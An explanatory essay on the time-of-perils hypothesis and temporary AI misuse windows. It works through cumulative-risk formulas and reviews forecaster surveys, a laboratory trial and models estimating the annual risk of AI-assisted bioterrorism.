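# The time-of-perils hypothesis and the total risk of catastrophe over a temporary AI misuse window

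## What is the time of perils, and how does a temporary AI misuse window relate to it?

The time-of-perils hypothesis is the view that humanity now runs an unusually high risk of destroying itself or its prospects, and that this risk will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries. A similar but narrower idea applies to artificial intelligence. On this view, AI gives terrorists, criminals and hostile states destructive abilities before adequate defences exist, so the danger rises for some years and then falls as the defences are built. The misuse window is this period of raised danger. Misuse here means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as distinct from AI systems pursuing harmful goals of their own.

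The time of perils and a temporary AI misuse window cover different dangers, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other. They are easy to confuse because both involve a period of high risk followed by a decline.

### From Sagan to Ord

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), he imagined a sequence that might repeat itself on many planets. Life forms, an intelligent species evolves, and that species discovers science and very soon afterwards acquires the means to wreck its own world. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish.

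This was speculation, because Sagan knew of only one technological civilisation and did not know how it would turn out. But the dates he lists before the passage give it some support. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered until 1974 that these gases attack the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but scientists understood the global consequences of a thermonuclear war only in 1983. Sagan thought technologies then under development probably held further dangers that nobody had yet noticed, some perhaps worse.

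Sagan also thought that self-sufficient settlements on several worlds would offer a way out of the time of perils, since a disaster on one would probably leave the others untouched. This shaped his reply to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who reasoned that we should assume we live at no special point in our species' lifetime. Gott concluded that humans will last at least 12 years and no more than 8 million, with 97.5% confidence in each bound. Sagan answered that our moment is special because we gained the power to destroy ourselves and the power to leave the planet at the same time. Our near-term prospects are therefore worse than Gott's reasoning implies, but our long-term prospects are better if we survive the near term.

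The philosopher Toby Ord opens the first chapter of *The Precipice* (2020) with Sagan's passage. He dates the start of the period to the first atomic explosion, when he thinks the threat from humanity itself first exceeded the threat from nature. His best guess is that humanity ran about a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century, and that the existential risk this century is about one in six. Spread evenly over a hundred years, one in six is a little under 0.2% a year. Ord presents these figures as judgements open to revision; there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

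Ord argues that such a period has to be short. A species that ran a one-in-six risk every century would have only about a 16% chance of lasting a thousand years, so within a few centuries humanity will either reduce the risk or be destroyed by it. This is a reason to think that the dangerous period will end, but not that it will end safely. Ord's separate reason for expecting humanity to survive is that human action causes the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them.

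### A precise version

The most exact statement of the hypothesis comes from a critic, the philosopher David Thorstad. In *High risk, low reward*, he writes *N* for the number of centuries the perilous period lasts, *r* for the risk of existential catastrophe in each of those centuries, and *r*<sub>l</sub> for the much smaller risk per century afterwards. His example of a high *r* is 20%, or about 0.22% a year. His blog post of the same name, which summarises the paper, describes the later risk as permanently low. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Time of perils*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, defines the hypothesis as the view that we now live in a period of unusually high existential risk, and doesn't mention what comes afterwards. Thorstad focuses on the later fall in risk because he argues that people who think today's risk is very high need it if they also want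 to claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad introduces the idea with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of all people and a war that kills everyone. The first would be worse than anything in history, but the survivors could rebuild, and Thorstad thinks they probably would. If they did, the war would count as a global catastrophe, an event that kills very many people but from which humanity can recover. Writers set very different minimum death tolls for a global catastrophe, so an estimate of the risk is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold its author used. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. For example, Ord includes a permanent dystopia among existential risks.

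The probabilities of the two kinds of catastrophe can differ widely, even for the most frightening events. Ord estimates a 10 to 50% chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have escalated to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. He warns against reading this as the chance that humanity would have ended, since it is far from certain that such a war would have destroyed civilisation.

### The hinge of history

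Parfit also wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", and people often treat this as the same idea as the time of perils. The philosopher MacAskill separated them in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He defines a time's influence as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it for later use. High extinction risk is one possible source of influence, and value lock-in is another. Suppose a coming technology will let the people or machines that control it impose their values on the rest of history. The leading candidate is AI of greater than human ability. The time leading up to its invention would then be extraordinarily influential even if nobody were in danger of extinction.

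Peril does not guarantee influence either. A century might be terribly dangerous and leave its inhabitants with no means of reducing the danger.

MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that we live at the most influential time ever, and one of his arguments would seem to count against the time of perils too. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, then before looking at any evidence we should put the chance that we are among the million most influential at one in a million trillion. Like Gott's argument, this makes any claim to live at a special moment suspect from the start. Mogensen (2022) replied in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the calculation assumes humanity survives, which someone who fears near-term extinction doubts. If *M* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the right starting probability is the average of 1/*M* across all possible futures, which short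 futures can make far larger than 1 divided by the average of *M*. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation, of 7.7 billion, is the last. Those futures alone contribute 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's figure. The size of a possible future is therefore a bad reason to dismiss the time of perils without looking at the risks.

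### The misuse window

The danger from a new technology often rises and later recedes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) starts from the observation that new technologies often bring new risks, some from deliberate misuse, and that society typically adapts over time. The worry about AI is that society will adapt too late.

Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the cost of training the best AI model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing a given level of ability drops steeply once someone has reached it. She says a task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. The ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, or hack the US power grid, is a fixed level of ability, so it will not stay for long with the few companies that reach it first. Toner calls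 the time between an ability's arrival in the leading models and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, governments and companies know what is coming and can prepare. A misuse window opens if the buffer ends before they have finished preparing, and it lasts until they finish.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opens his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with a question from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* about how an alien civilisation survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. He treats misuse separately from the risk that AI systems will act on harmful goals of their own. On misuse, he fears that AI could give people who want to kill on a large scale the skill that most of them have lacked. He doubts that a biological attack would come as soon as one became widely possible, but over millions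 of people and a few years he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with deaths potentially in the millions. The length of the window therefore matters, because a risk that looks tolerable in any one year can become intolerable over enough years.

Amodei is more pessimistic about biological attacks than cyberattacks, because pathogens spread by themselves, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment quickly across large populations. He thinks cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people, and he has at least some hope that defenders can keep up with them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that even cyber conflict is too varied for an overall answer about which side AI will favour, since it will help attackers in some respects, help defenders in others, and in some make no difference. There may well be several misuse windows,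 with different dates and levels of risk, in which case "the" misuse window is a convenient name for their combined effect.

Not everyone who describes the window expects it to close safely. Toner thinks society usually copes with dangerous new tools by adapting, and that adapting is the most realistic approach here. But she is not very optimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical upheaval.

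### One source of risk and all of them

The misuse window concerns only one source of danger, and humanity could recover from many of the disasters that might occur during it. Toner, for example, counts an attack as catastrophic if it causes thousands or millions of deaths. The time of perils concerns existential risk from all sources, including nuclear war, pathogens engineered without AI, and AI systems that escape human control.

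The misuse window and the time of perils overlap, but only the most extreme misuse risks count towards the time of perils. Amodei discusses two examples. One is "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which in the worst case might crowd out all other life on Earth. The other is a global dictatorship that uses AI to make itself nearly impossible to overthrow, which would be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever.

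The time of perils and the misuse window can end at different times. Suppose, for illustration, that existential risk from all sources is 0.20% a year, that AI misuse accounts for 0.03 percentage points of it, and that better defences then eliminate the misuse part. The misuse window has closed, but existential risk is still 0.17% a year, so the time of perils continues almost as before. The reverse is also possible. If AI helped attackers kill a million people at a time but gave them no way to end civilisation, existential risk could fall to a very low level while the misuse window remained fully open. We can safely infer only that if misuse alone creates a high existential risk, the time of perils cannot end until the existential part of the misuse risk has gone.

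The time-of-perils hypothesis also requires risk, once it falls, to stay low through every technology still to come. A misuse window closes when defences catch up with a particular set of abilities, and a later generation of models may open another. If hospitals and power companies learn to withstand AI-assisted hacking, that is good evidence about one window but very little evidence about risk over the next thousand years.

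### The shape of the curve

Much of the disagreement about both ideas concerns four quantities: how high the annual hazard is, how long it stays high, how fast it falls, and what floor it reaches. The annual hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a particular year if it has not happened before. The floor is the risk that remains after the dangerous period ends.

Suppose we graph the annual hazard of a misuse attack that kills at least a million people, again using invented figures. The hazard starts at 0.1%, rises to 1% as capable models spread, and stays there for five years. It then falls over ten years as defences come into use, and levels off at 0.2%. The height and length of the plateau account for much of the total risk, as calculated in the next section, but ten years of gradual decline can add as much risk as several years at the peak. The window closes once defences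 have caught up about as far as they are going to, but the hazard in this example remains at twice its starting level, so AI has made the world permanently more dangerous.

In Thorstad's model, existential risk from all sources stays at *r* for *N* centuries and then drops immediately to *r*<sub>l</sub>, so the model leaves out the speed of the fall. By Ord's estimates, the risk rose from one in a hundred last century to one in six this century, and it would keep rising if humanity's power kept growing faster than its wisdom. On a graph of this risk over centuries, a misuse window lasting a decade or two would appear as a narrow bump, perhaps a barely visible one if few of the attacks it allowed could threaten humanity's survival.

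The floor has to meet a much stricter standard on the second graph. Ord calls the safe condition after the perils existential security, in which risk is low and stays low. According to *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the annual risk must either keep falling indefinitely or hold steady at an extremely low level, because even a very small constant risk makes catastrophe almost certain given enough time. Most governments would find it tolerable to end up with a one in ten thousand chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. But if the annual risk of existential catastrophe stayed at that level, the expected time until one occurred would be ten thousand years, and Ord expects Earth to remain habitable for hundreds of millions.

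## How does a short period of high risk add up?

The cumulative risk of a catastrophe is the chance that it happens at least once during a given period. It depends on the annual risk and how long that risk lasts, so a few dangerous years can carry as much risk as centuries of comparative safety.

### A constant hazard

The easiest way to calculate cumulative risk is to start from the chance of escape. Call the annual hazard *h*. The chance of getting through the first year is 1 − *h*. If the catastrophe has not happened by then, the chance of getting through the next year is again 1 − *h*, so the chance of getting through both is (1 − *h*)<sup>2</sup>. After *T* years it is (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>, and the cumulative risk is what remains:

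cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>

If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year for ten years, the chance of avoiding one is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90.4%, and the cumulative risk is 9.6%. Adding 1% ten times gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the futures in which a catastrophe would happen twice. The error is small here but grows with the total. For a risk of 5% a year over twenty years, addition gives 100%, but the true figure is 64%.

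| Annual hazard | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.2% | 63.6% | 86.7% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

A five-year AI misuse window with a 5% annual risk of catastrophe would carry a total risk of 22.6%. At 0.1% a year, the same total would take about 256 years to build up, roughly the time since 1770.

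Conversely, if the annual hazard is constant, a cumulative risk *P* over *T* years implies an annual hazard of 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy uses forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate an "annual peril rate", the extra mortality risk in each year of a time of perils. Forecasts for several dates help because a single long-range forecast is compatible with very different patterns of annual risk. For example, a 20% risk over eighty years could mean 0.28% every year, or 2.2% a year for ten years and none afterwards.

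### A hazard that rises and falls

A misuse window is unlikely to have a constant hazard. If the hazard differs from year to year, the chance of escape is the product (1 − *h*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *h*<sub>3</sub>) and so on. When *h* is small, 1 − *h* is very close to e<sup>−*h*</sup>, and multiplying exponentials amounts to adding their exponents. So if *H* is the sum of all the annual hazards, the chance of escape is about e<sup>−*H*</sup>, and

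cumulative risk ≈ 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>

The result is exact if we treat the hazard as a rate that acts continuously, and *H* is then the area under the hazard curve. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year. In that example, *H* is 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11%.

Each part of the hazard curve adds separately to *H*. In the invented misuse curve from earlier, the hazard of an attack that kills at least a million people stays at 1% for five years and then falls to 0.2% over ten. The plateau adds 0.05 to *H*. If the fall is steady, the hazard averages 0.6% over those ten years and adds another 0.06. The total is 0.11, for a cumulative risk of 10.4%, compared with 1.5% if the hazard had stayed at its original 0.1% for all fifteen years. Even if defences arrive on time, more than half of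 the risk can come while they are still spreading.

Some hazards fall fast enough that the cumulative risk levels off below 100%. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year and halves every two years. The area under the whole curve, *H*, is the starting hazard times the halving time, divided by the natural logarithm of 2, which gives 0.05 × 2 / 0.693, or 0.144. The cumulative risk over all time is therefore 13.4%. About half of that risk falls in the first two years, and less than half a percentage point remains after ten years. If the hazard took four years to halve, *H* would double and the cumulative risk would be 25%.

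Now suppose the hazard follows the same path but stops falling when it reaches 0.1%, after a little over eleven years.

| Time since the start | Hazard keeps halving | Hazard stops at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| 100 years | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| 1,000 years | 13.4% | 67.7% |
| 5,000 years | 13.4% | 99.4% |

The floor adds little to the total risk over twenty years but accounts for most of it over a thousand. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that humanity has some chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe only if *H* stays finite over unlimited time. *H* grows without limit if there is a permanent floor, or if the hazard falls towards zero too slowly. For example, if the hazard *t* years from now is 5% divided by 1 + *t*, it eventually falls below any positive level, but *H* still grows without limit. If the hazard is 5%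 divided by (1 + *t*)<sup>2</sup>, *H* never exceeds 0.05 and the total risk never exceeds 4.9%.

Even when catastrophe is certain eventually, it can take a very long time to happen. Under the slow decline just described, the total risk is only 29% after a thousand years. Natural disasters also set a floor on the annual risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out of their model. They cite an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000, which adds up to no more than about 1.1% over ten thousand years. An annual floor of 0.1% from human causes would be at least 870 times as high.

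### Many attackers, each very unlikely to strike

We can make an annual hazard of 1% from misuse less arbitrary by breaking it into parts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calculates the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate at which people attempt attacks, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the severity of a successful attack. Multiplying the first two gives the hazard. If a million people could attempt an attack, an average of one does so each year, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the hazard is about 1% a year. AI could raise the number of attempts by making more people capable of an attack, or raise the success rate by helping them carry it out. Doubling either has the same effect on *H*.

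The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used a model of this kind to study how long a civilisation can last once many of its members can end it. He applied it to other planets as well as Earth, since short lifetimes would explain why we haven't heard from other civilisations. In the model, *E* is the number of people, groups or states that have the means to end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The model assumes that they act independently and that the first use is fatal, so the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>. This is the constant-hazard formula with *E* chances of disaster each year instead of one. The median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

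Sotos puts *E* at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology could raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found over 1.5 million author names, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. If new discoveries raised *E* to 10,000 and each person had a one in ten million chance per year of using the weapon, the median survival time would be about 700 years, but the risk would reach 1% in ten years. With a million such people, keeping the risk below 1% for ten years would require each person's annual chance to be under one in a billion, which Sotos suspects human nature makes impossible. Growth in *E* of 1% a year would cut a median survival time of 600 years to about 190.

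These results depend heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. Writing papers about genetics is very different from being able to build and release a weapon that ends civilisation. Sotos partly concedes this when he says far fewer people engineer organisms. His values of *P* are suppositions, and they cover accidents as well as deliberate attacks. He also assumes the weapon never fails. The model is better evidence about how the risk grows with the number of capable people than about how long humanity has left.

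Amodei's worry about biological attacks rests on the same kind of sum, "added up across millions of people and a few years". He also considers a link between skill and motive that Sotos's count of scientists leaves out. Until now, most people with the skill to build a biological weapon have had no wish to use one, because someone disciplined enough to become an expert virologist is unlikely to want to commit mass murder. AI could give that skill to people who do. In Sotos's terms, this would raise *E*, and it may also raise the average *P*, because the newcomers would be more dangerous than the scientists already counted.

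Amodei thinks the best objection is that being able to do something terrible doesn't mean that anyone will do it. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and may take months of patient work even with an AI's help. He replies that this is flimsy protection, because the motive only has to arise once and some attackers, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have been willing to prepare for a long time.

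That reply shows that the risk could be high, but not that it is. Suppose AI puts such an attack within reach of ten million people. The total risk over five years reaches 10% if each of them has only about a one in 475 million chance per year of carrying it out. If the real chance is ten times smaller, the total is about 1%, and if it is ten times larger, the total is about 65%. Nobody has reliable intuitions about the difference between one in 47 million and one in 4.7 billion, so the number of possible attackers isn't enough to show whether the total risk is high.

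The historical record is more informative about attempts than about catastrophes. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, or about two every three years, which killed nine people in total. Leigh concludes that a lack of capability, not willingness, has held attackers back. If he is right, even with no increase in attempts, the annual hazard would be about 1.3% if one in fifty attempts caused a catastrophe. But this assumes that every past attacker would have killed on a huge scale if they could, which is doubtful. The perpetrators of the attack that injured the most people, for example, put salmonella on salad bars in Oregon.

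### Risks that come from taking a step

The risk described so far builds up with time, but not all risks do. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risk, which comes from being in a dangerous condition, and step risk, which comes from moving into a new one. Asteroids are a state risk. Unless someone can deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk arises only when the transition begins, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the transition takes.

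Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, illustrates state and step risks with a heart patient. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, which "relentlessly accumulates over time". Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. The surgery represents the creation of an AI far more capable than humans. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also treats this event as a step risk. The total risk jumps soon after such a system appears and then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has occurred or the system can prevent others.

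The same formula gives the total risk from a series of steps if we count steps instead of years. Ten steps with a 1% risk each give a total risk of 9.6%, whether people take them over two years or twenty.

One source of danger can produce both kinds of risk. Li Gan applies the distinction to frontier AI in two November 2026 papers, though both are about AI escaping human control, not misuse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) divides the hazard at any moment into a state part, from having a model of a given capability in use, and a step part, from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. The paper's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That corresponds to an *H* of 1.39, which the scenario splits equally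 between state and step. Either half alone would give a 50% chance, so removing all the step risk would still leave two-thirds of the original probability.

Misuse looks mostly like a state risk, because each year that dangerous models are widely available and defences are missing gives every possible attacker another chance. But the release of a much stronger model could also set off a burst of attacks against weaknesses that nobody has had time to fix. That part would be a step risk, which depends more on the number and size of the releases than on how much time passes. Whether slowing down helps depends on the mix, since extra time adds to state risk but does not necessarily add to step risk.

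### Not knowing the hazard

The formulas need a value for *h*, and nobody knows it. Using the average of the plausible values overstates the cumulative risk. Suppose the annual hazard is equally likely to be 0% or 3%, and that it lasts for twenty years. The cumulative risk is 0% in the first case and 45.6% in the second, which average to 22.8%. Using the average hazard of 1.5% would instead give 26.1%.

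Uncertainty about the hazard lowers the total risk because each further increase in the hazard adds less to cumulative risk. Only the first catastrophe counts, so part of a very high hazard falls on futures where one has already happened and adds nothing to the total. The gap between the known and uncertain cases widens with time. Over a hundred years, a known hazard of 1.5% a year gives a total risk of 78%, but the uncertain hazard cannot take the total above 50%, because there is a 50% chance that there was never any danger.

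When some attackers are more dangerous than others, the spread in *P* around its average shortens a civilisation's expected survival, although the effect is tiny if all of them are very unlikely to strike. When all attackers share the same *P* but its value is uncertain, the spread makes survival more likely. Sotos argues that any spread shortens expected survival, which is wrong in the second case.

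Uncertainty about the annual hazard lowers the total risk only in comparison with a hazard fixed at the average of the possibilities. People often use their single most likely value instead, which can understate the risk. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the annual hazard is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 5%. Their most likely value gives a risk of 2.0% over twenty years. Taking both possibilities into account gives 8.2%, most of which comes from the less likely 5% hazard.

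Uncertainty can also make a hazard seem to fall when it hasn't changed. In the first example, each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the annual hazard is 0% rather than 3%. After twenty such years, the chance that it is 3% has dropped from 50% to about 35%, and the best estimate of next year's hazard has fallen from 1.5% to about 1.1%, even though no defence has improved. A forecaster who predicts that the estimated hazard will decline may therefore expect only that we will learn more about the hazard, not that the misuse window will close.

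### When one attack affects the next

Attacks tend to cluster because attackers read the same manuals, belong to the same movements and get access to the same model on the same day. Suppose we expect an average of 0.2 attacks over some period. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is 18.1%. If they always come in pairs, the expected number is the same but the chance of at least one is only 9.5%. We therefore can't calculate the cumulative risk from the expected number of attacks unless we know how strongly they cluster.

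Years are not independent either, at least for catastrophes that humanity survives. Insurers often use a compound Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a steady average rate and each does a random amount of damage. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers this model for AI disasters but calls it simplistic. The model is easy to work with because it assumes that an attack last year makes no difference to the chance of one next year. With a 2% annual hazard for twenty years, the model gives a 33% chance of at least one attack and a 6.2% chance of two or more.

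After an attack that killed a million people, governments would spend heavily on defence and restrict access to dangerous models and materials, but other attackers would learn that the method works. Neither response changes the 33% chance of at least one attack, because both begin only after the first. The chance of a second attack within the twenty years falls to 3.3% if the defensive response is stronger and halves the hazard from then on, and rises to 10.9% if imitation is stronger and doubles it.

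Ord told Andy Fitch in a conversation about *The Precipice* that an existential catastrophe rules out this kind of learning, because there is no next time. Any lessons have to come from smaller disasters, and people do not always act on those lessons. The Australian Treasury's transcript of the Giblin lecture lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that new pathogens could spread quickly. When COVID arrived, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests.

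## How large is the annual risk from AI misuse?

Published estimates of the annual risk from AI misuse mostly concern biological attacks. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people or more, the central estimates range from about 0.1% a year if AI helps attackers a little to about 1.5% if it helps them a lot. Over a ten-year misuse window, these annual rates add up to a total risk of between 1% and 14%.

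No AI-assisted attack has come close to killing that many people, so the risk can't be estimated from the frequency of past attacks. The available estimates are either people's judgements or the outputs of models that rely on such judgements. They also cover different events, and most of the higher ones apply only if AI has a particular ability.

### What forecasters expect

The largest survey of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy in short-term forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

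The institute then asked how the risk would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

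A hazard of 1.5% a year gives a total risk of 7.3% over five years, 14.0% over ten and 26.1% over twenty. The 0.3% baseline alone would give 3.0% over ten years, so the experts tied about 11 percentage points of the ten-year risk to this ability. The institute asked only about 2028, and these totals assume that the hazard stays at its 2028 level throughout the window.

The condition has since come true, but a later survey suggests that experts have not raised their estimate to 1.5%. Some months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%.

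The two surveys had different participants, and some of the later ones may not have heard about o3's result. Answers to conditional questions also generally depend on what else respondents imagine would be true. Someone who expects AI to match top virologists after 2030, when asked to suppose it happens by early 2026, will imagine AI advancing faster than expected in every respect. They may also assume that a model with such a score could guide a beginner through real laboratory work. If a model then reaches the score without these other advances, they can reasonably decide that the test meant less than they had thought. The 1.5% is therefore better evidence about the danger of the ability the test was meant to measure than about the danger from o3.

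The forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely, so their median conveys little. A quarter of them put the annual risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Over twenty years, those figures give totals of 0.1% and 18.2%. If we treat every forecaster as equally likely to be right, we should use the mean of their answers, which must be at least 0.33% and could be far higher. Parry and colleagues count laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even the lowest estimates include some risk unrelated to misuse.

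In the 2025 survey, the experts expected safeguards to remove most of the added danger. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Over ten years, those rates would give total risks of 11.8% and 3.9%. However, the institute's fuller description of the safeguards includes a requirement that the leading models stay proprietary, which would rule out releasing their weights publicly.

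### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

An AI model that scores well on a virology test increases the danger only if it helps people do things they otherwise could not. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it remained unclear how useful the model would be to a novice. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

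In one study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had access to an equipped laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

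That is four people against five, which is too few to show that AI made no difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with AI slightly hindering people or more than doubling their success rate, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for the models available that summer.

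Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before the results came out, the median participant in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Afterwards, 65 of them forecast the risk of a major outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models, the median rose to 0.7% if a quarter of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group finished, and to 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded.

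They did not expect such results soon, and their median forecast was that 7% of an AI group would finish in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. But there is now good reason to expect more, because much of the failure in 2025 came from bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations for one of the tasks. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had made the right preparatory choices and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had made workable choices, so the success rate among them was 41%. The models had often recommended the wrong choice, and 2026 models no longer make these mistakes.

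The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% was a sensible response to the trial but a poor guide to the hazard at the end of 2026. Laboratory trials also may not represent real attackers well. Participants had free equipment and materials but only eight weeks, whereas an attacker would have to find the equipment but could take years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect.

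### A model of lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates the risk only from individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti divides the possible attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many could make a suitable virus, how many of those the authorities or other obstacles would stop, and how many would try in a given year. He then puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at 20%.

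Righetti does the same kind of calculation as Sotos but has evidence for more of the inputs, drawn from past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. His baseline is about 89,000 capable people and a hazard of 0.15% a year. He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people rises to about 981,000 and the hazard to 1.0% a year, if nobody takes further precautions.

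The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the hazard only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newcomers are less likely to attack. He puts the annual chance of an attempt at 0.3 in a million for the biologists with doctorates and, even with AI's help, at 0.06 in a million for the science graduates. Amodei's argument about skill and motive implies instead that the science graduates would be the more dangerous group. If they were as likely to make an attempt as the biologists, Righetti's 1.0% would be three to four times as high. Nobody has good data on either rate, since both are far too small to observe.

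Righetti's 90% range for the hazard with AI's help runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. Over ten years, his central estimate gives a total risk of 9.6%, and the ends of the range give 1.5% and 75%. He asked six experts and five superforecasters to make their own estimates with the model. They broadly agreed with him but gave somewhat lower estimates. Their median annual hazard rose from 0.1% without AI's help to 0.6% with it, which gives a total risk of 5.8% over ten years.

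The model also estimates expected deaths by combining the chance of an epidemic with its severity. Righetti's central guess is that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year with AI's help, or to 50,000 if AI can also help attackers find new viruses. The 14,000 figure is the middle of a very lopsided range, from 1,200 to 305,000. The average would be higher, and it is the right figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

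These figures cover only part of the risk from biological misuse because they leave out governments, larger terrorist groups and attacks using agents that do not spread from person to person. However, the 1.0% assumes that AI raises the share of novices who succeed by ten percentage points. The 2025 trial, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, found no increase in the share who finished.

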